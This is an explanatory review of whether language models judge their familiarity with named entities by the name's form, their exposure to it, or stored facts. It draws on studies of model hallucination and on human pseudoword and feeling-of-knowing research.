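# Do language models judge whether they know an entity from how its name looks or from what they have stored?

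## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of writing. People routinely ask them about *entities*, which are particular things with names, such as a politician, a village, a drug or a film. A *familiarity claim* is a model's statement, or its answer to a yes/no question, that it knows or recognises an entity. Models make such claims about things that exist and things that do not. Researchers have not settled what these claims depend on. They could depend on the facts a model has stored, how often the name occurred in its training text, or only how closely the name resembles real ones.

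In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested small open models on very different kinds of names. LeBron James is a famous basketball player, and Leo Barnhorst is an obscure real one. Wilson Brown, a player they treat as non-existent, has a name made of two ordinary English names. Xarzith comes from a made-up science-fiction sentence, and the name looks invented.

If a model says it knows LeBron James, its answer could come from stored facts, from exposure to the name in training, or from the name looking ordinary. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, could not recall Leo Barnhorst's details and gave his birthplace as Berlin. If it says it knows him, the answer could still come from the name looking real, or perhaps from a few mentions in the training text. For Wilson Brown, the player, a yes could come only from how the name looks, or perhaps from other people who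 share parts of it. Xarzith doesn't even look like a real name, so a model that says it knows Xarzith may just say yes to most things.

### Three accounts

According to the **form account**, a model's claims to know a name depend on the name's *wordlikeness*, meaning how closely the string resembles the real words or names of a language. The idea comes from research on human readers, who accept some *pseudowords* (strings with normal spelling and no meaning) more readily than others. This depends partly on neighbourhood density, the number of real words one small change away. The account's distinctive prediction is that models will claim to know *invented names*, which refer to nothing, more often when they are more name-like, even though no model has stored a fact about any of them.

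The **knowledge account** says that a model's claims to know an entity depend on facts it has stored and can retrieve. Ferrando and colleagues defend a version of this account, based on internal signals that mark whether a model can recall facts about an entity. If two real names are equally common in the training text and equally ordinary in spelling, only this account predicts that the model will claim to know the one it can state facts about and not the other.

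On the **exposure account**, models judge whether they know an entity by how widely known its name is or how often they have seen it, whether or not they learned anything about its bearer. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, came to this view after asking models which of two entities they recognised better. The answers tracked general fame rather than each model's own record of producing facts. The account can be tested on names about which a model can retrieve nothing, where the model should still say more often that it knows the better-known ones.

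A model could of course use all three kinds of evidence at once, in which case the dispute is about their weights.

### Tokens and name probability

A language model receives text as *tokens* rather than letters. Tokens are words or pieces of words, selected by how frequent they are, and a tokenizer cuts the text into them. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whose tokenizer keeps *glass* whole, cuts the Italian pseudoword *mesetta* into *mes* and *etta*, and breaks *silargloipe* into four pieces. The ending *-etta* is an Italian diminutive, so the model receives something it can use, whereas none of the four pieces of *silargloipe* isolates a meaningful Italian part. The cuts can also hide structure that a reader would see, as when *glisten* becomes *g* and *listen*. The *surface form* of a name, meaning the string apart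 from what it refers to, is therefore not quite the same for a model as for a person.

At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *name probability* is the product of these values over the tokens of the name, and researchers usually give its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. For a name of three tokens:

log P(name) = log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + log p(t₃ | t₁, t₂)

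Every extra token lowers the total log-probability. If each token has probability 0.1, a two-token name scores −4.6 in natural logarithms and a four-token name −9.2. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −2.3 for both. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) uses this length-corrected score for whole answers. The choice of score matters a good deal for names, because the raw sum is lower for long names and the average does not show their length.

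A name's probability under a language model does not directly measure its wordlikeness or the model's exposure to it. "Wilson Brown" can be fairly probable even if no player has that name, because both parts are common. People find a rare word like *precancellation* familiar because they know its parts. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) compares human familiarity ratings with log probabilities from GPT-J, an older open model, and finds that familiar parts do not raise the model's probabilities in the same way. The comparison covers dictionary words, not names, but it suggests that a low probability does not necessarily mean a string looks odd.

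### Stored facts and retrievable facts

"Knowing" an entity also needs a definition. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguish storing a fact from recalling it. In their example, a model may correctly say that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which famous band first played there. They say a model *encodes* a fact if it gets the fact right more than half the time in at least one of two tasks that recreate the original passage. It *knows* the fact only if it passes the same threshold on all four of their ordinary questions, two in each direction.

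*Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a particularly clear case of the gap, with a vocabulary word instead of an entity. When given the definition of *unilateralism*, the open model Qwen2.5-72B answered *isolationism* in all 21 attempts, yet it chose the right word from four options whatever order they were in. When the prompt added that the word begins with *u*, the model produced it in all 20 samples. So a model that claims to know something and then cannot produce it may still have something relevant stored, and a researcher who scores the claim as baseless could be wrong about why the model made it.

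*Retrievable knowledge*, the stricter notion, means specific true facts that a model can produce when asked and could not have guessed. Li and Shi credit a model only for a correct, specific fact that does not follow from the wording of the question. Under this rule, fictional people and products score 0.02 or less on their scale from 0 to 1, while fictional academic papers reach 0.06 because a model can make a good guess from a descriptive title. Ferrando and colleagues use a looser rule. They label an entity known if the model gets at least two attributes right and unknown if it gets every attribute wrong, and they discard the cases in between. They acknowledge that some correct answers may be guesses. For example, one of their attributes for cities is the country, which a model can sometimes guess from the spelling of the city's name, so the form of the name can affect their measure of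 knowledge.

### Why ordinary names do not separate the accounts

In everyday data, the factors behind the three explanations are usually correlated. Writers mention famous entities often, so models learn more about them, and a tokenizer that keeps frequent strings whole tends to split their names into fewer pieces. Frequent names also look typical, partly because they help determine what a typical name looks like.

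*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), an earlier study by Li, reports a correlation of 0.77 between Wikipedia page views and recognition by models, on a subset of 78 test questions. Token counts are also informative. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested a family of Polish models on 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 fabricated athletes. Under the smaller models' tokenizer, the famous names averaged 3.2 tokens, the obscure ones 4.0 and the fabricated ones 3.9. A randomly chosen famous athlete has a shorter token sequence than a randomly chosen fabricated one about 68% of the time, counting ties as half, so a procedure that used only length would appear to know athletes somewhat better than chance. Brzezinka almost entirely removed this advantage for writers and musicians by matching lengths more closely. It persisted for cities under the same tokenizer, because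 a few major cities are single tokens and no invented city can be.

The factors sometimes vary independently, which makes a decisive experiment possible. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) examines names in Devanagari, the script of Marathi, and checks whether a model's internal state for each name is closest to its state for the same name in Latin letters. A match is less likely for names with more tokens. But among 159 names of 11 or 12 tokens, 36 matched and 123 did not, so length leaves much of the variation unexplained. Exposure to a name can also differ from knowledge of the entity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives the example of a famous bridge whose name appears in thousands of texts, only a small fraction of which mention the year it opened. Exposure includes both how often a particular string appears and how often the entity appears under all its names. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim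 Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, for an entity's standard name, the string's own frequency adds little to predictions of factual accuracy once the entity's total frequency is included.

### Scoring a yes

Suppose a researcher asks three models whether they know 100 entities they can state facts about and 100 invented names. The *hit rate* is the share of known entities that a model claims to know. A *false claim* is a claim to know something that does not exist or about which the model can retrieve nothing, and the *false-claim rate* is the share of such items that the model claims to know. The figures below are made up for illustration.

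| Model | Hit rate | False-claim rate | Correct overall | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 70% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| B | 50% | 10% | 70% | 1.28 | +0.64 |
| C | 90% | 10% | 90% | 2.56 | 0 |

Model B makes far fewer false claims than model A, but it is no better at telling real entities from invented ones. It just says yes less. Signal detection theory, a tool from psychology, separates the two qualities. It assumes that each name gives rise to some amount of evidence and that the model says yes when the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity*, d′, measures how far apart the evidence for known and unknown items lies, and the *criterion*, c, locates the threshold. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-claim rate, the formulas are

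d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A negative c means a general readiness to say yes, known as *response bias*, which raises hits and false claims together.

This problem arises in tests of entity names. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested language models on more than 60,000 invented terms and entities and counted *abstentions*, replies that decline to answer or say that the thing is unknown or may not exist. The three models that abstained most on invented names, including Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to abstain more on common, real ones. Part of their good score therefore seems to reflect general caution rather than an ability to recognize invented names.

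The formulas cannot always separate sensitivity from bias. They could not in an experiment described in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), because hit rates were close to 100% and only false alarms varied. A test that uses only world-famous and invented names risks the same outcome. The formulas also assume that the evidence is equally spread out for both kinds of item. Cacioli found unequal spread in all three models he tested, though he used trivia answers, not names.

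When a study produces a graded score instead of a yes or no, researchers often report the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen known item scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For example, if two known entities score 0.9 and 0.6 and two invented names score 0.7 and 0.2, the known entity scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Halving every score leaves the AUROC at 0.75, although the number of items above a threshold of 0.5 falls from three to none. AUROC measures how well the scores rank the items, but it doesn't measure how often the model would claim to know them.

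### Four things that studies measure

A **stated claim** is what the model writes when someone asks whether it knows an entity. Few studies of names measure this familiarity claim directly.

Researchers measure the **probability of "yes"** before the model writes anything. Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song, and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No". Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "Yes" even for entities it did not know. The probability is finer-grained than a written reply, but the two can disagree. *My Answer is C* (2024) shows that when older chat-trained models answer multiple-choice questions, their first-token probabilities heavily misrepresent the answers they go on to write.

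An **internal signal** comes from the model's intermediate calculations. In each layer, a model computes a long list of numbers for every token, and researchers can train a simple classifier, or *probe*, to read some property from them. Brzezinka's probes separated famous from fabricated names with an AUROC of 0.99 or higher at every model size. Yet an audit of 2,520 of the same models' answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or fabricated ones, found only two refusals and one hedged reply. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a wider gap between probes and answers when models judged whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The probes told the two apart well, but the models' own answers often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Evidence that a model registers an entity as unknown therefore does not show what the model will claim about it.

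The last measurement is a **made-up answer to a question that takes the entity's existence for granted**, such as where an invented event took place. The model may be going along with that assumption without finding the name familiar. Across six models, Jung and Gonen recorded false answers to 16.2% of questions about whether an invented thing exists and to 33.4% of questions about what it means. For Gemma 3 12B, on a subset of invented terms, the rates were 33% and 87%. The difference was reversed for Llama 3.1 8B, which wrongly accepted 14% of the same terms as real but gave a made-up date for fewer than 1% of them. Jung and Gonen count a reply that declines to give a date as an abstention even if it still assumes that the thing exists, so a low rate of made-up answers does not rule out familiarity claims.

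## How readers mistake invented words for real ones

Psychologists have long studied a simpler version of this question in people, using the *lexical decision task*. A string of letters appears on a screen, and the participant presses one key if it is a word and another if it is not. Some strings are real words and the rest are pseudowords such as *shink*. Researchers usually ask participants to answer quickly without making too many mistakes. They record each answer and how long it took.

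A reader's "yes" to a pseudoword is the closest human counterpart of a model's false claim to know an entity. A slow "no" suggests that the pseudoword was hard to reject, so response times can show that spelling influences people even when they get nearly every item right. A language model's written answer has no comparable response time, but the model's probability of "yes" serves a similar purpose.

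Some versions of the task ask people whether they *know* each word, which is closer to a claim of familiarity. They warn people that some items are invented and that claiming to know those will lose them points. In one such test, 70% of the items were real words, partly because many readers can't tell a very rare word from a pseudoword. People are also inconsistent. When researchers showed participants the same strings twice, some answers changed, and the researchers estimated from this that even an ideal model could predict only 83–91% of the choices.

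### Measuring how wordlike a string is

The oldest common measure is *Coltheart's N*, which takes its name from the psychologist Max Coltheart. It is the number of real words that a single letter substitution can produce from a string, with the other letters staying in place. The value depends on which words are on the list. Suppose a very small language has only ten words:

*drink, month, ninth, shank, shine, shrink, sink, slink, stink, think*

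The pseudoword *shink* has an N of 5 because changing one letter can turn it into *shank*, *shine*, *slink*, *stink* or *think*. *Sink* and *shrink* look just as similar but do not count because they have a different number of letters. The pseudoword *zinth* has an N of 1 because it can become only *ninth*.

Counting neighbours by sound can give a different result from counting them by letter. *Ninth* has a different vowel from *zinth*, so the two words are more than one sound apart. Albright (2007), in *Gradient phonological acceptability as a grammatical effect*, gives *zinth* as an example of a fairly ordinary-looking pseudoword with no sound neighbours, even when added or removed sounds count. The choice between letters and sounds matters less in languages with regular spelling. Goikoetxea, Arantzeta and SanMartin (2023), in *Bridging Natural Language Processing and Psycholinguistics*,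 use letter neighbours instead of sound neighbours for Basque and Spanish.

N works poorly for long strings because most of them have no neighbours. Psychologists introduced *OLD20* (orthographic Levenshtein distance 20) in 2008 to deal with this. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. *Smile* is two steps from *similes* because it needs an extra *i* and an extra *s*. OLD20 is the average distance from a string to its 20 closest words, so a low value means the string resembles many words.

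For example, *condition* has an OLD20 of 2.4 and *pistachio* has 4.3. Neither has a neighbour by Coltheart's definition, so N is 0 for both. Across 35,502 English words, the absolute correlation with the time people took to accept a word was 0.61 for OLD20 and 0.34 for N. This advantage is relevant to names because a full name is often longer than a typical word.

Other measures ignore whole words and look at sequences of letters or sounds. The usual starting point is the probability that one letter follows another:

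P(b | a) = number of times *ab* occurs / number of times *a* occurs before anything

Here "anything" includes the end of the word. On the ten-word list, six words begin with *s*, *h* follows *s* in three of its six occurrences, and *i* follows *h* in two of six. *N* always follows *i*, *k* follows *n* in seven cases out of eleven, and *k* always ends the word. The probability of *shink* is the product of these values:

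6/10 × 3/6 × 2/6 × 1 × 7/11 × 1 ≈ 0.064

No word on the list begins with *z*, so the same calculation gives *zinth* a probability of zero.

| Measure on the ten-word list | *shink* | *zinth* |
|---|---|---|
| Coltheart's N | 5 | 1 |
| Average distance to the three closest words | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Letter-sequence probability | 0.064 | 0 |

Multiplying the probabilities of a string's letter pairs lets a single unseen pair outweigh everything else. Albright explains that many researchers prefer to average the probabilities, which allows a common ending to make up for a strange beginning. A language model's probability for a name can also be calculated as a total or an average. The main difference is that the model uses tokens and takes account of everything that came before, not just the previous letter.

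Measures of how probable a word's sound sequences are tend to agree with measures of how many neighbours, or similar-sounding real words, it has. Vitevitch and Luce (1998) explain that a sequence is probable because many words contain it, and those words are likely to be neighbours. This makes it hard to tell whether a person who finds *shink* wordlike is thinking of *think* and *sink* or has learned which letters go together.

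### The Generalized Neighborhood Model

Todd Bailey and Ulrike Hahn developed a more flexible measure of resemblance in 2001, the *Generalized Neighborhood Model*. A string receives some support from every known word, and closer words give more. Albright states the formula as

support(i) = Σ weight(w) × e^(−d(i,w) / s)

The sum runs over all known words *w*. The distance d(i,w) measures how different the string *i* is from the word, with swapping a sound for a similar one counting as a smaller change than swapping it for a very different one. The weight depends on the word's frequency. The sensitivity *s* sets how fast support falls with distance, and a smaller *s* gives the closest words a larger advantage.

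Albright lists the five closest words to two pseudowords. For *zin* they are *zen*, *sin*, *din*, *in* and *zing*, at distances from 0.609 to 0.720. For *snulp* they are *snub*, *sulk*, *slump*, *snuff* and *null*, at distances from 1.260 to 1.400. If every weight and *s* are 1, these words give *zin* a support of 2.59 and *snulp* 1.34, a ratio of about 1.9. If *s* is 0.5, support falls to 1.35 for *zin* and 0.36 for *snulp*, and the ratio rises to about 3.7.

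The drawback of this flexibility is that researchers must choose the parameters by fitting the model to people's ratings. Bailey and Hahn's best fit gave the most weight to words of medium frequency rather than to the most common words. If that holds for names, an invented name that resembles one world-famous name might seem less familiar than one that resembles several moderately common names.

Bailey and Hahn wanted to know whether people judge how wordlike an invented word is by its sequence of sounds or by its resemblance to whole words. In *Determinants of Wordlikeness* (1998), they noted that researchers generally equated wordlikeness with the possible sequences of sounds in a language. Their 2001 study compared measures of both on the same ratings and found that resemblance to whole words contributed more. Sequence knowledge improved their overall model by only 6–9%.

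Albright disputes this ranking. He tested several models on Bailey and Hahn's ratings and on a separate set he had collected with Bruce Hayes. Resemblance to whole words predicted Bailey and Hahn's ratings slightly better than sequence probability did, but sequence probability explained most of the variation in the other set. The result depends on which pseudowords people rate, so a researcher who finds that "wordlike" names attract more false claims would still have to say which kind of wordlikeness was responsible.

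Neural networks also may not respond to resemblance as people do. In *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn*, Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney used the Generalized Neighborhood Model to compare how 107 Spanish speakers and small transformers inflected invented verbs. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models, and these were trained only on Spanish verb forms. In two of the three training conditions, the networks were more likely to use an irregular pattern when the invented verb resembled real irregular ones. The human answers showed no such effect.

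That comparison concerns grammar, not familiarity. There were only 749 human answers to analyse, compared with about 8,000 from the networks in each condition, so a weak human effect would have been harder to detect. The invented verbs were also originally designed to avoid resembling real ones.

### What makes a pseudoword hard to reject

In 1977, Coltheart and three colleagues were the first to test the effect of neighbourhood size directly. They compared strings with many and few neighbours while controlling for how common the real words were. People took longer to reject pseudowords with many neighbours, but neighbourhood size did not affect how fast they accepted real words.

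In 1989 Sally Andrews reported that people accept a rare word faster when it has many neighbours, while common words show little or no benefit. Resemblance to other words thus makes it easier to say "yes" to both rare words and pseudowords, though "yes" is the wrong answer for a pseudoword.

The effect of neighbourhood size on pseudowords is less uniform than this suggests. In a 1992 experiment that controlled letter-pair frequency, Andrews found no effect of neighbourhood size on the time readers took to reject pseudowords. The control doesn't seem to explain this result, because another experiment in the same series found that letter-pair frequency made no difference either.

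Grainger and Jacobs (1996), in *Orthographic Processing in Visual Word Recognition*, suspected that it matters how common the neighbours are. They showed 25 French students 40 four-letter pseudowords mixed with 40 real words. Half the pseudowords had few neighbours (2.3 on average) and half had many (7.7 on average). Within each half, some had at least one very common neighbour (more than 100 occurrences per million words of text) and the others had none.

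Students made more errors on pseudowords with many neighbours, but only when all the neighbours were fairly uncommon. If at least one was very common, having many neighbours made no reliable difference. Pseudowords with a very common neighbour were also easier to reject overall.

Grainger and Jacobs then tested 25 more students on pseudowords that each had about eight neighbours, of which zero, one or at least three were very common. Students were fastest to reject the pseudowords with three or more very common neighbours. False "yes" answers took 600 milliseconds on average, compared with 629 for correct answers to real words, so accepting a pseudoword did not usually take long deliberation.

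A pseudoword can also resemble a real word in sound. A *pseudohomophone* is a pseudoword pronounced like a real word, as *brein* is pronounced like *brain*. People typically take longer to reject pseudohomophones than pronounceable strings like *brulk* that sound like no real word. The usual explanation is that the sound of *brein* activates the stored sound of *brain*, and with it some of the meaning. Counting letter substitutions can miss this resemblance, because *brane* also sounds like *brain* but is more than one substitution away from it.

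People can apparently stop relying on sound when it misleads them. In *Phonological recoding and lexical access*, Davelaar, Coltheart and colleagues studied real words that share a pronunciation, such as *sail* and *sale*. Sharing a pronunciation affected response times when the pseudowords were strings like *slint*. The effect disappeared for the same real words when the pseudowords were strings like *brane*, which a reader can't reject by sound.

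### A fast familiarity value and a slower check

David Balota and James Chumbley proposed an influential explanation in 1984. In their model, each string quickly produces a single value for how familiar and meaningful it seems. The reader quickly answers "yes" if the value is above an upper limit and "no" if it is below a lower one. If the value falls in between, the reader does a slower check, for instance by comparing the spelling with words they know.

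Suppose, for illustration, that familiarity runs from 0 to 100, and that readers quickly accept anything above 70, quickly reject anything below 30, and check anything in between more slowly. *Table* scores 90 and a string of random consonants scores 5, so readers judge both quickly. The pseudoword *zinth* might score 25, just low enough for a fast rejection, while *shink* might score 50 because it resembles so many words. Readers have to check *shink* more slowly, which is why pseudowords with many neighbours take longer to reject.

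The same limits explain why neighbours have the opposite effect on rare words. A rare word with few neighbours might score 60 and need the check, while an equally rare one with many neighbours might score 72 and get a fast "yes". Extra familiarity makes little difference to *table*, which is already well above the upper limit. The pseudohomophone *brein* gains some familiarity from its sound and the meaning that comes with it, so it too is likely to fall between the limits.

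Familiarity varies from one occasion to the next, and sometimes a pseudoword's familiarity passes the upper limit. The reader then accepts it as a word without checking. This would fit the fast false "yes" answers in Grainger and Jacobs's experiment.

The model implies that response times partly reflect how people make the decision, not only how fast they find a word in memory. In related experiments that support this, researchers measured how fast people could think of an associate for a word, such as *nurse* for *doctor*. This speed still helped to predict lexical decision times after they accounted for the word's frequency, its length and how long it took to pronounce. People seem to decide faster on words with more accessible meanings, even though they are not asked what the words mean.

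### When many partial matches add up to a yes

Balota and Chumbley's model does not show how neighbours produce a familiarity value. Grainger and Jacobs simulated this step with their *multiple read-out model*, a network that has one unit for each word.

The letters of a string activate the units of all words that share them, and activation builds over a series of computing cycles. Units also inhibit one another, so a strongly active word suppresses its competitors. The model has a separate threshold for each of the three quantities it tracks: the activation of each unit, the total activation of all units, and the time since the string appeared.

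If a single unit reaches its threshold, the model has identified a particular word and the answer is "yes". If the total reaches its threshold, the answer is also "yes", although the model may not have identified any word. Grainger and Jacobs compare this to a fast guess. If neither happens before time runs out, the answer is "no".

Their example of a risky pseudoword is *vill*. Many words resemble it, so the total rises early. A high early total suggests that the string is probably a word, so the model lowers the threshold for the total and extends the time limit. Both changes make a false "yes" more likely, and the longer time limit also makes a correct "no" slower. *Flur* activates fewer words, so the total stays low and the model usually runs out of time and answers "no".

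Inhibition explains why very common neighbours can make a pseudoword easier to reject. Common words start out more active in the network, so several of them together suppress the other neighbours and one another, which lowers total activation in the early cycles. Without inhibition, common neighbours would raise the total and slow readers' rejections. Grainger and Jacobs derived this prediction from the model before running their second pseudoword experiment, so it is better evidence for the model than a close fit to results they already had.

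The overall fit is less persuasive. In the first pseudoword experiment, the model's times had a correlation of 0.95 with the average human times across seven conditions. But Grainger and Jacobs could adjust two of the three thresholds, and in their simulations of word recognition they changed the settings between experiments to reproduce the human pattern. They also deliberately left sound and meaning out of the model, so it cannot explain pseudohomophones as it stands.

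Another series of experiments gave independent reason to think that people adjust their thresholds. Groups of 30 students judged the same 60 rare French words under different conditions. When the pseudowords in the test were very wordlike, students did not respond reliably faster to words with an average of 5.8 neighbours than to words with an average of 1.7. They did respond faster when the pseudowords were less wordlike, and also when the instructions stressed speed.

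The likely reason is that total activation is a useful shortcut only if real words tend to produce more of it than the pseudowords in the test. When the pseudowords are very wordlike, the shortcut is unreliable, so people rely more on identifying the word. Under time pressure they return to using the shortcut more, and in the experiment they also made many more errors.

On the form account, language models answer questions about names by something like the total, so enough partial matches produce a "yes" even when the model retrieves no particular entity. The other route, through a single unit, does not quite match the knowledge account, because a word unit in this model of reading stores only a spelling. A reader could recognise *unilateralism* as a word without being able to define it, just as a language model might recognise a name it has often encountered without being able to state any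 facts about its bearer. Such recognition is closer to the exposure account.

### How to build pseudowords that give nothing away

If people adapt to the pseudowords in a test, researchers have to build them carefully. A simple method is to change one letter of a real word, but this guarantees at least one neighbour and can produce strange letter sequences. Another is *n-gram sampling*, in which a program chooses each letter according to how often it follows the previous one, two or three letters. From the ten-word list, such a program could produce *shink*. It could also produce *sink*, so researchers have to remove real words from the output.

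Strings made in this way have plausible letter sequences, but they may not match any particular real word in length or structure. *Wuggy*, a program by Emmanuel Keuleers and Marc Brysbaert, starts from a real word and generates invented words to match it. It divides each syllable into an opening, a vowel and an ending, such as *bl*, *e* and *nd* in *blend*. It then replaces one or more of these parts with others that occur in the language, which might give *plend*, and compares the candidates with the original on criteria such as length, the frequency of the transitions between parts, and OLD20.

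Automatic matching makes very large tests practical. Researchers used the program Wuggy to create a matching invented word for each of about 28,700 British English words. Judging all the real and invented words would have taken one person more than 32 hours, so the researchers split the list between two groups of about 40 people each. The same approach could supply invented names for tests of language models, as long as the program learns from real names instead of dictionary words.

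Even when each pseudoword is matched to a real word, the list as a whole can contain a pattern that distinguishes the two. If a program often replaces endings with *-nth*, for example, each pseudoword might look plausible alone, but participants could soon learn that strings ending in *-nth* are never words. They would then answer correctly without consulting their vocabulary.

In 2011, Keuleers and Brysbaert published a simple algorithm called LD1NN that can reveal such patterns. It goes through a test in order and has no dictionary. For each new string, it finds the most similar strings that have already appeared and uses the share of them that were words as its estimate of the probability that the new string is a word. A regression then tests how well these estimates predict which items are words, as Keuleers describes in *ldknn*, the manual for a later software version.

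For example, suppose a participant has seen the words *think* and *drink* and the pseudowords *zopth* and *vunth*. If the next string is *stink*, the algorithm predicts a word, because *stink* is two letter changes from both words and further from the pseudowords. For *zinth*, the closest strings are the two pseudowords, so it correctly predicts a pseudoword. It would get *month* wrong, because the pseudowords are closest to that too. If the algorithm is right much more often than wrong over a whole test, the items contain a pattern that doesn't depend on knowing the words.

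Keuleers and Brysbaert used the LD1NN algorithm to detect differences between a set of words and several sets of supposedly matched pseudowords. They also compared its estimates with human response times in three large studies. People accepted a word faster when the algorithm predicted a word from the preceding items, and more slowly when it predicted a pseudoword. Participants may therefore pick up on these differences too, although the result doesn't prove that they use the algorithm's procedure.

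Tests of language models can have a similar problem. Token counts alone separated Brzezinka's famous athletes from his invented ones somewhat better than chance. A model that answers each question in a separate conversation can't learn from earlier items as a human participant can. But a probe trained on known and invented names can pick up any regular difference between the two lists, so a high score might reflect how someone made up the names.

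### When resemblance matters most

In lexical decision, a string's resemblance to other words matters most when readers can't quickly find a meaning for it. They recall the meaning of a common word like *table* almost at once, so extra neighbours make little difference. They take longer with rare words, which gives the neighbours time to affect the decision. A pseudoword has no meaning of its own, so readers judge it mostly by how it looks and sounds.

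This is only a tendency. In one experiment by Grainger and Jacobs, people responded *faster* to common words that had a very common neighbour than to common words without one, so resemblance can affect even easy items. Responses also depend on how much time people have and how wordlike the other pseudowords are.

For names, the human evidence suggests that resemblance to real names should have little effect on answers about LeBron James and much more on answers about an obscure player like Leo Barnhorst or an invented one. A test of only celebrities and strange-looking strings like *Xarzith* could easily miss this effect. The test needs obscure real names and plausible invented ones. The invented names should vary in how closely they resemble real names, but match the real ones in length and other obvious features.

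## The case that models judge by the form of the name

A model that says it knows an entity implies that it could answer questions about it, which is more than a reader implies by accepting a string as a word. The closest human judgement is the *feeling of knowing*, a person's belief that they have an answer in memory. It can arise before they find the answer or after they have failed to find it. An early theory, from 1965, held that people have an internal monitor that detects whether the answer is in memory. Later experiments suggested that people often judge by how familiar the question seems, which takes less effort. This use of familiarity is the best human precedent for the form account.

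### Familiar numbers and unknown answers

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, gave people arithmetic problems with two-digit numbers, such as 23 × 27, and repeated some of them many times. Each time, participants had 850 milliseconds to decide whether to retrieve the answer from memory or calculate it. If they chose to retrieve it, they had to start answering within 1.4 seconds, which is too little time to calculate. If they chose to calculate, they had 20 seconds. A fast, correct retrieval earned much more than a calculation, so people had a reason to choose retrieval whenever they thought they knew the answer.

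Participants usually chose well. But the experimenters also switched the operator in some problems, so that someone who had practised 25 + 39 now saw 25 × 39. Participants did not know the new answers, yet they chose retrieval as often as they did for the original problems. Overall, how often people had seen the parts of a problem predicted their choices better than whether they knew the answer.

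An invented name such as Wilson Brown is like a switched problem because each part is familiar but the combination matches nothing the model has stored.

Another possible explanation is that someone who sees 25 × 39 might mistake it for the practised sum, 25 + 39, begin to recall 64, and choose retrieval because of that wrong answer. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, tested this with problems that people saw often but rarely answered. On about five of every seven appearances, the screen went blank as soon as the participant chose whether to retrieve or calculate, so people became familiar with the problem but learned little about its answer.

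The more often the 20 participants had seen such a problem, the more often they chose retrieval. After the researchers adjusted for the total time participants had spent looking at each problem, participants chose retrieval as often for the rarely answered problems as for the ordinary ones. Yet they knew the answers to only 9.6% of the rarely answered problems, compared with 25.9% of the others, so half-remembered answers can't easily explain their choices.

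For language models, the two experiments support different accounts. Switching the operator makes a new problem from familiar parts, which fits the form account. Repeatedly showing a problem without its answer makes the whole problem familiar, which is closer to the exposure account.

Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, used word pairs to test separately how the cue and the answer affect the feeling of knowing. Participants first rated the pleasantness of half the cue words, which made those cues more familiar. This raised their feeling of knowing the second word in the pair but did not help them recall it. Generating the second word instead of just reading it improved recall but did not change the feeling of knowing. In a later experiment with general knowledge questions, earlier exposure to either the cue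 or the answer raised the feeling of knowing, so the familiarity of the cue is probably not the only influence.

### How much comes to mind

Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, proposed a rival explanation, the *accessibility* account. In this account, people try to recall the answer and judge whether they know it by how much comes to mind and how easily. They can't directly tell which pieces of what they recall are correct, so wrong ones also add to the feeling of knowing.

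He showed 30 students 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. After 18 seconds of a distracting task, the students reported as many letters as they could remember. They then estimated, from 0 to 100, their chance of picking out the string from eight options. The average estimate was 17.9 when they reported no letters and 87.6 when they reported four.

Wrong letters also raised the estimates. Koriat compared cases with the same number of correct letters, and in 19 of 20 comparisons the students were more confident when they had reported more wrong ones. But wrong letters usually went with a lower chance of recognising the string. The students' estimates were still fairly accurate overall because 88.8% of the letters they reported were correct, which made the number of letters that came to mind a good guide.

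Judging by accessibility, or how easily details can be produced, differs from the knowledge account of language models, which requires true facts. A model can easily produce a likely birthplace or team for an invented athlete. If it judged by accessibility, it would count those made-up details as evidence that it knew the person.

Koriat and Ravit Levy-Sadot later combined the two explanations in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (2001). They start with Israeli participants who were asked which US state Yale University is in. None of them knew, but 42% gave a wrong answer, naming nine states between them. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognising the right one at 45%, but the actual figure was 8%. A similar question about the College of William and Mary produced no answers and little feeling of knowing. The possible answers are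 the same for both questions, so the difference seems to come from the name of the college. On the combined account, a familiar name makes people search their memory, and whatever they find adds to their feeling of knowing.

To test this, Koriat and Levy-Sadot wrote 18 sets of four questions. One set covered the composer and the choreographer of each of two ballets, *Swan Lake* and the much less famous *The Legend of Joseph*. People can think of more composers than choreographers, so a question about a composer brings more candidates to mind. In preliminary ratings, the familiar names scored 9.0 out of 10 on average and the unfamiliar ones 2.8. In 40 seconds, people could list about seven members of the larger categories and two of the smaller ones.

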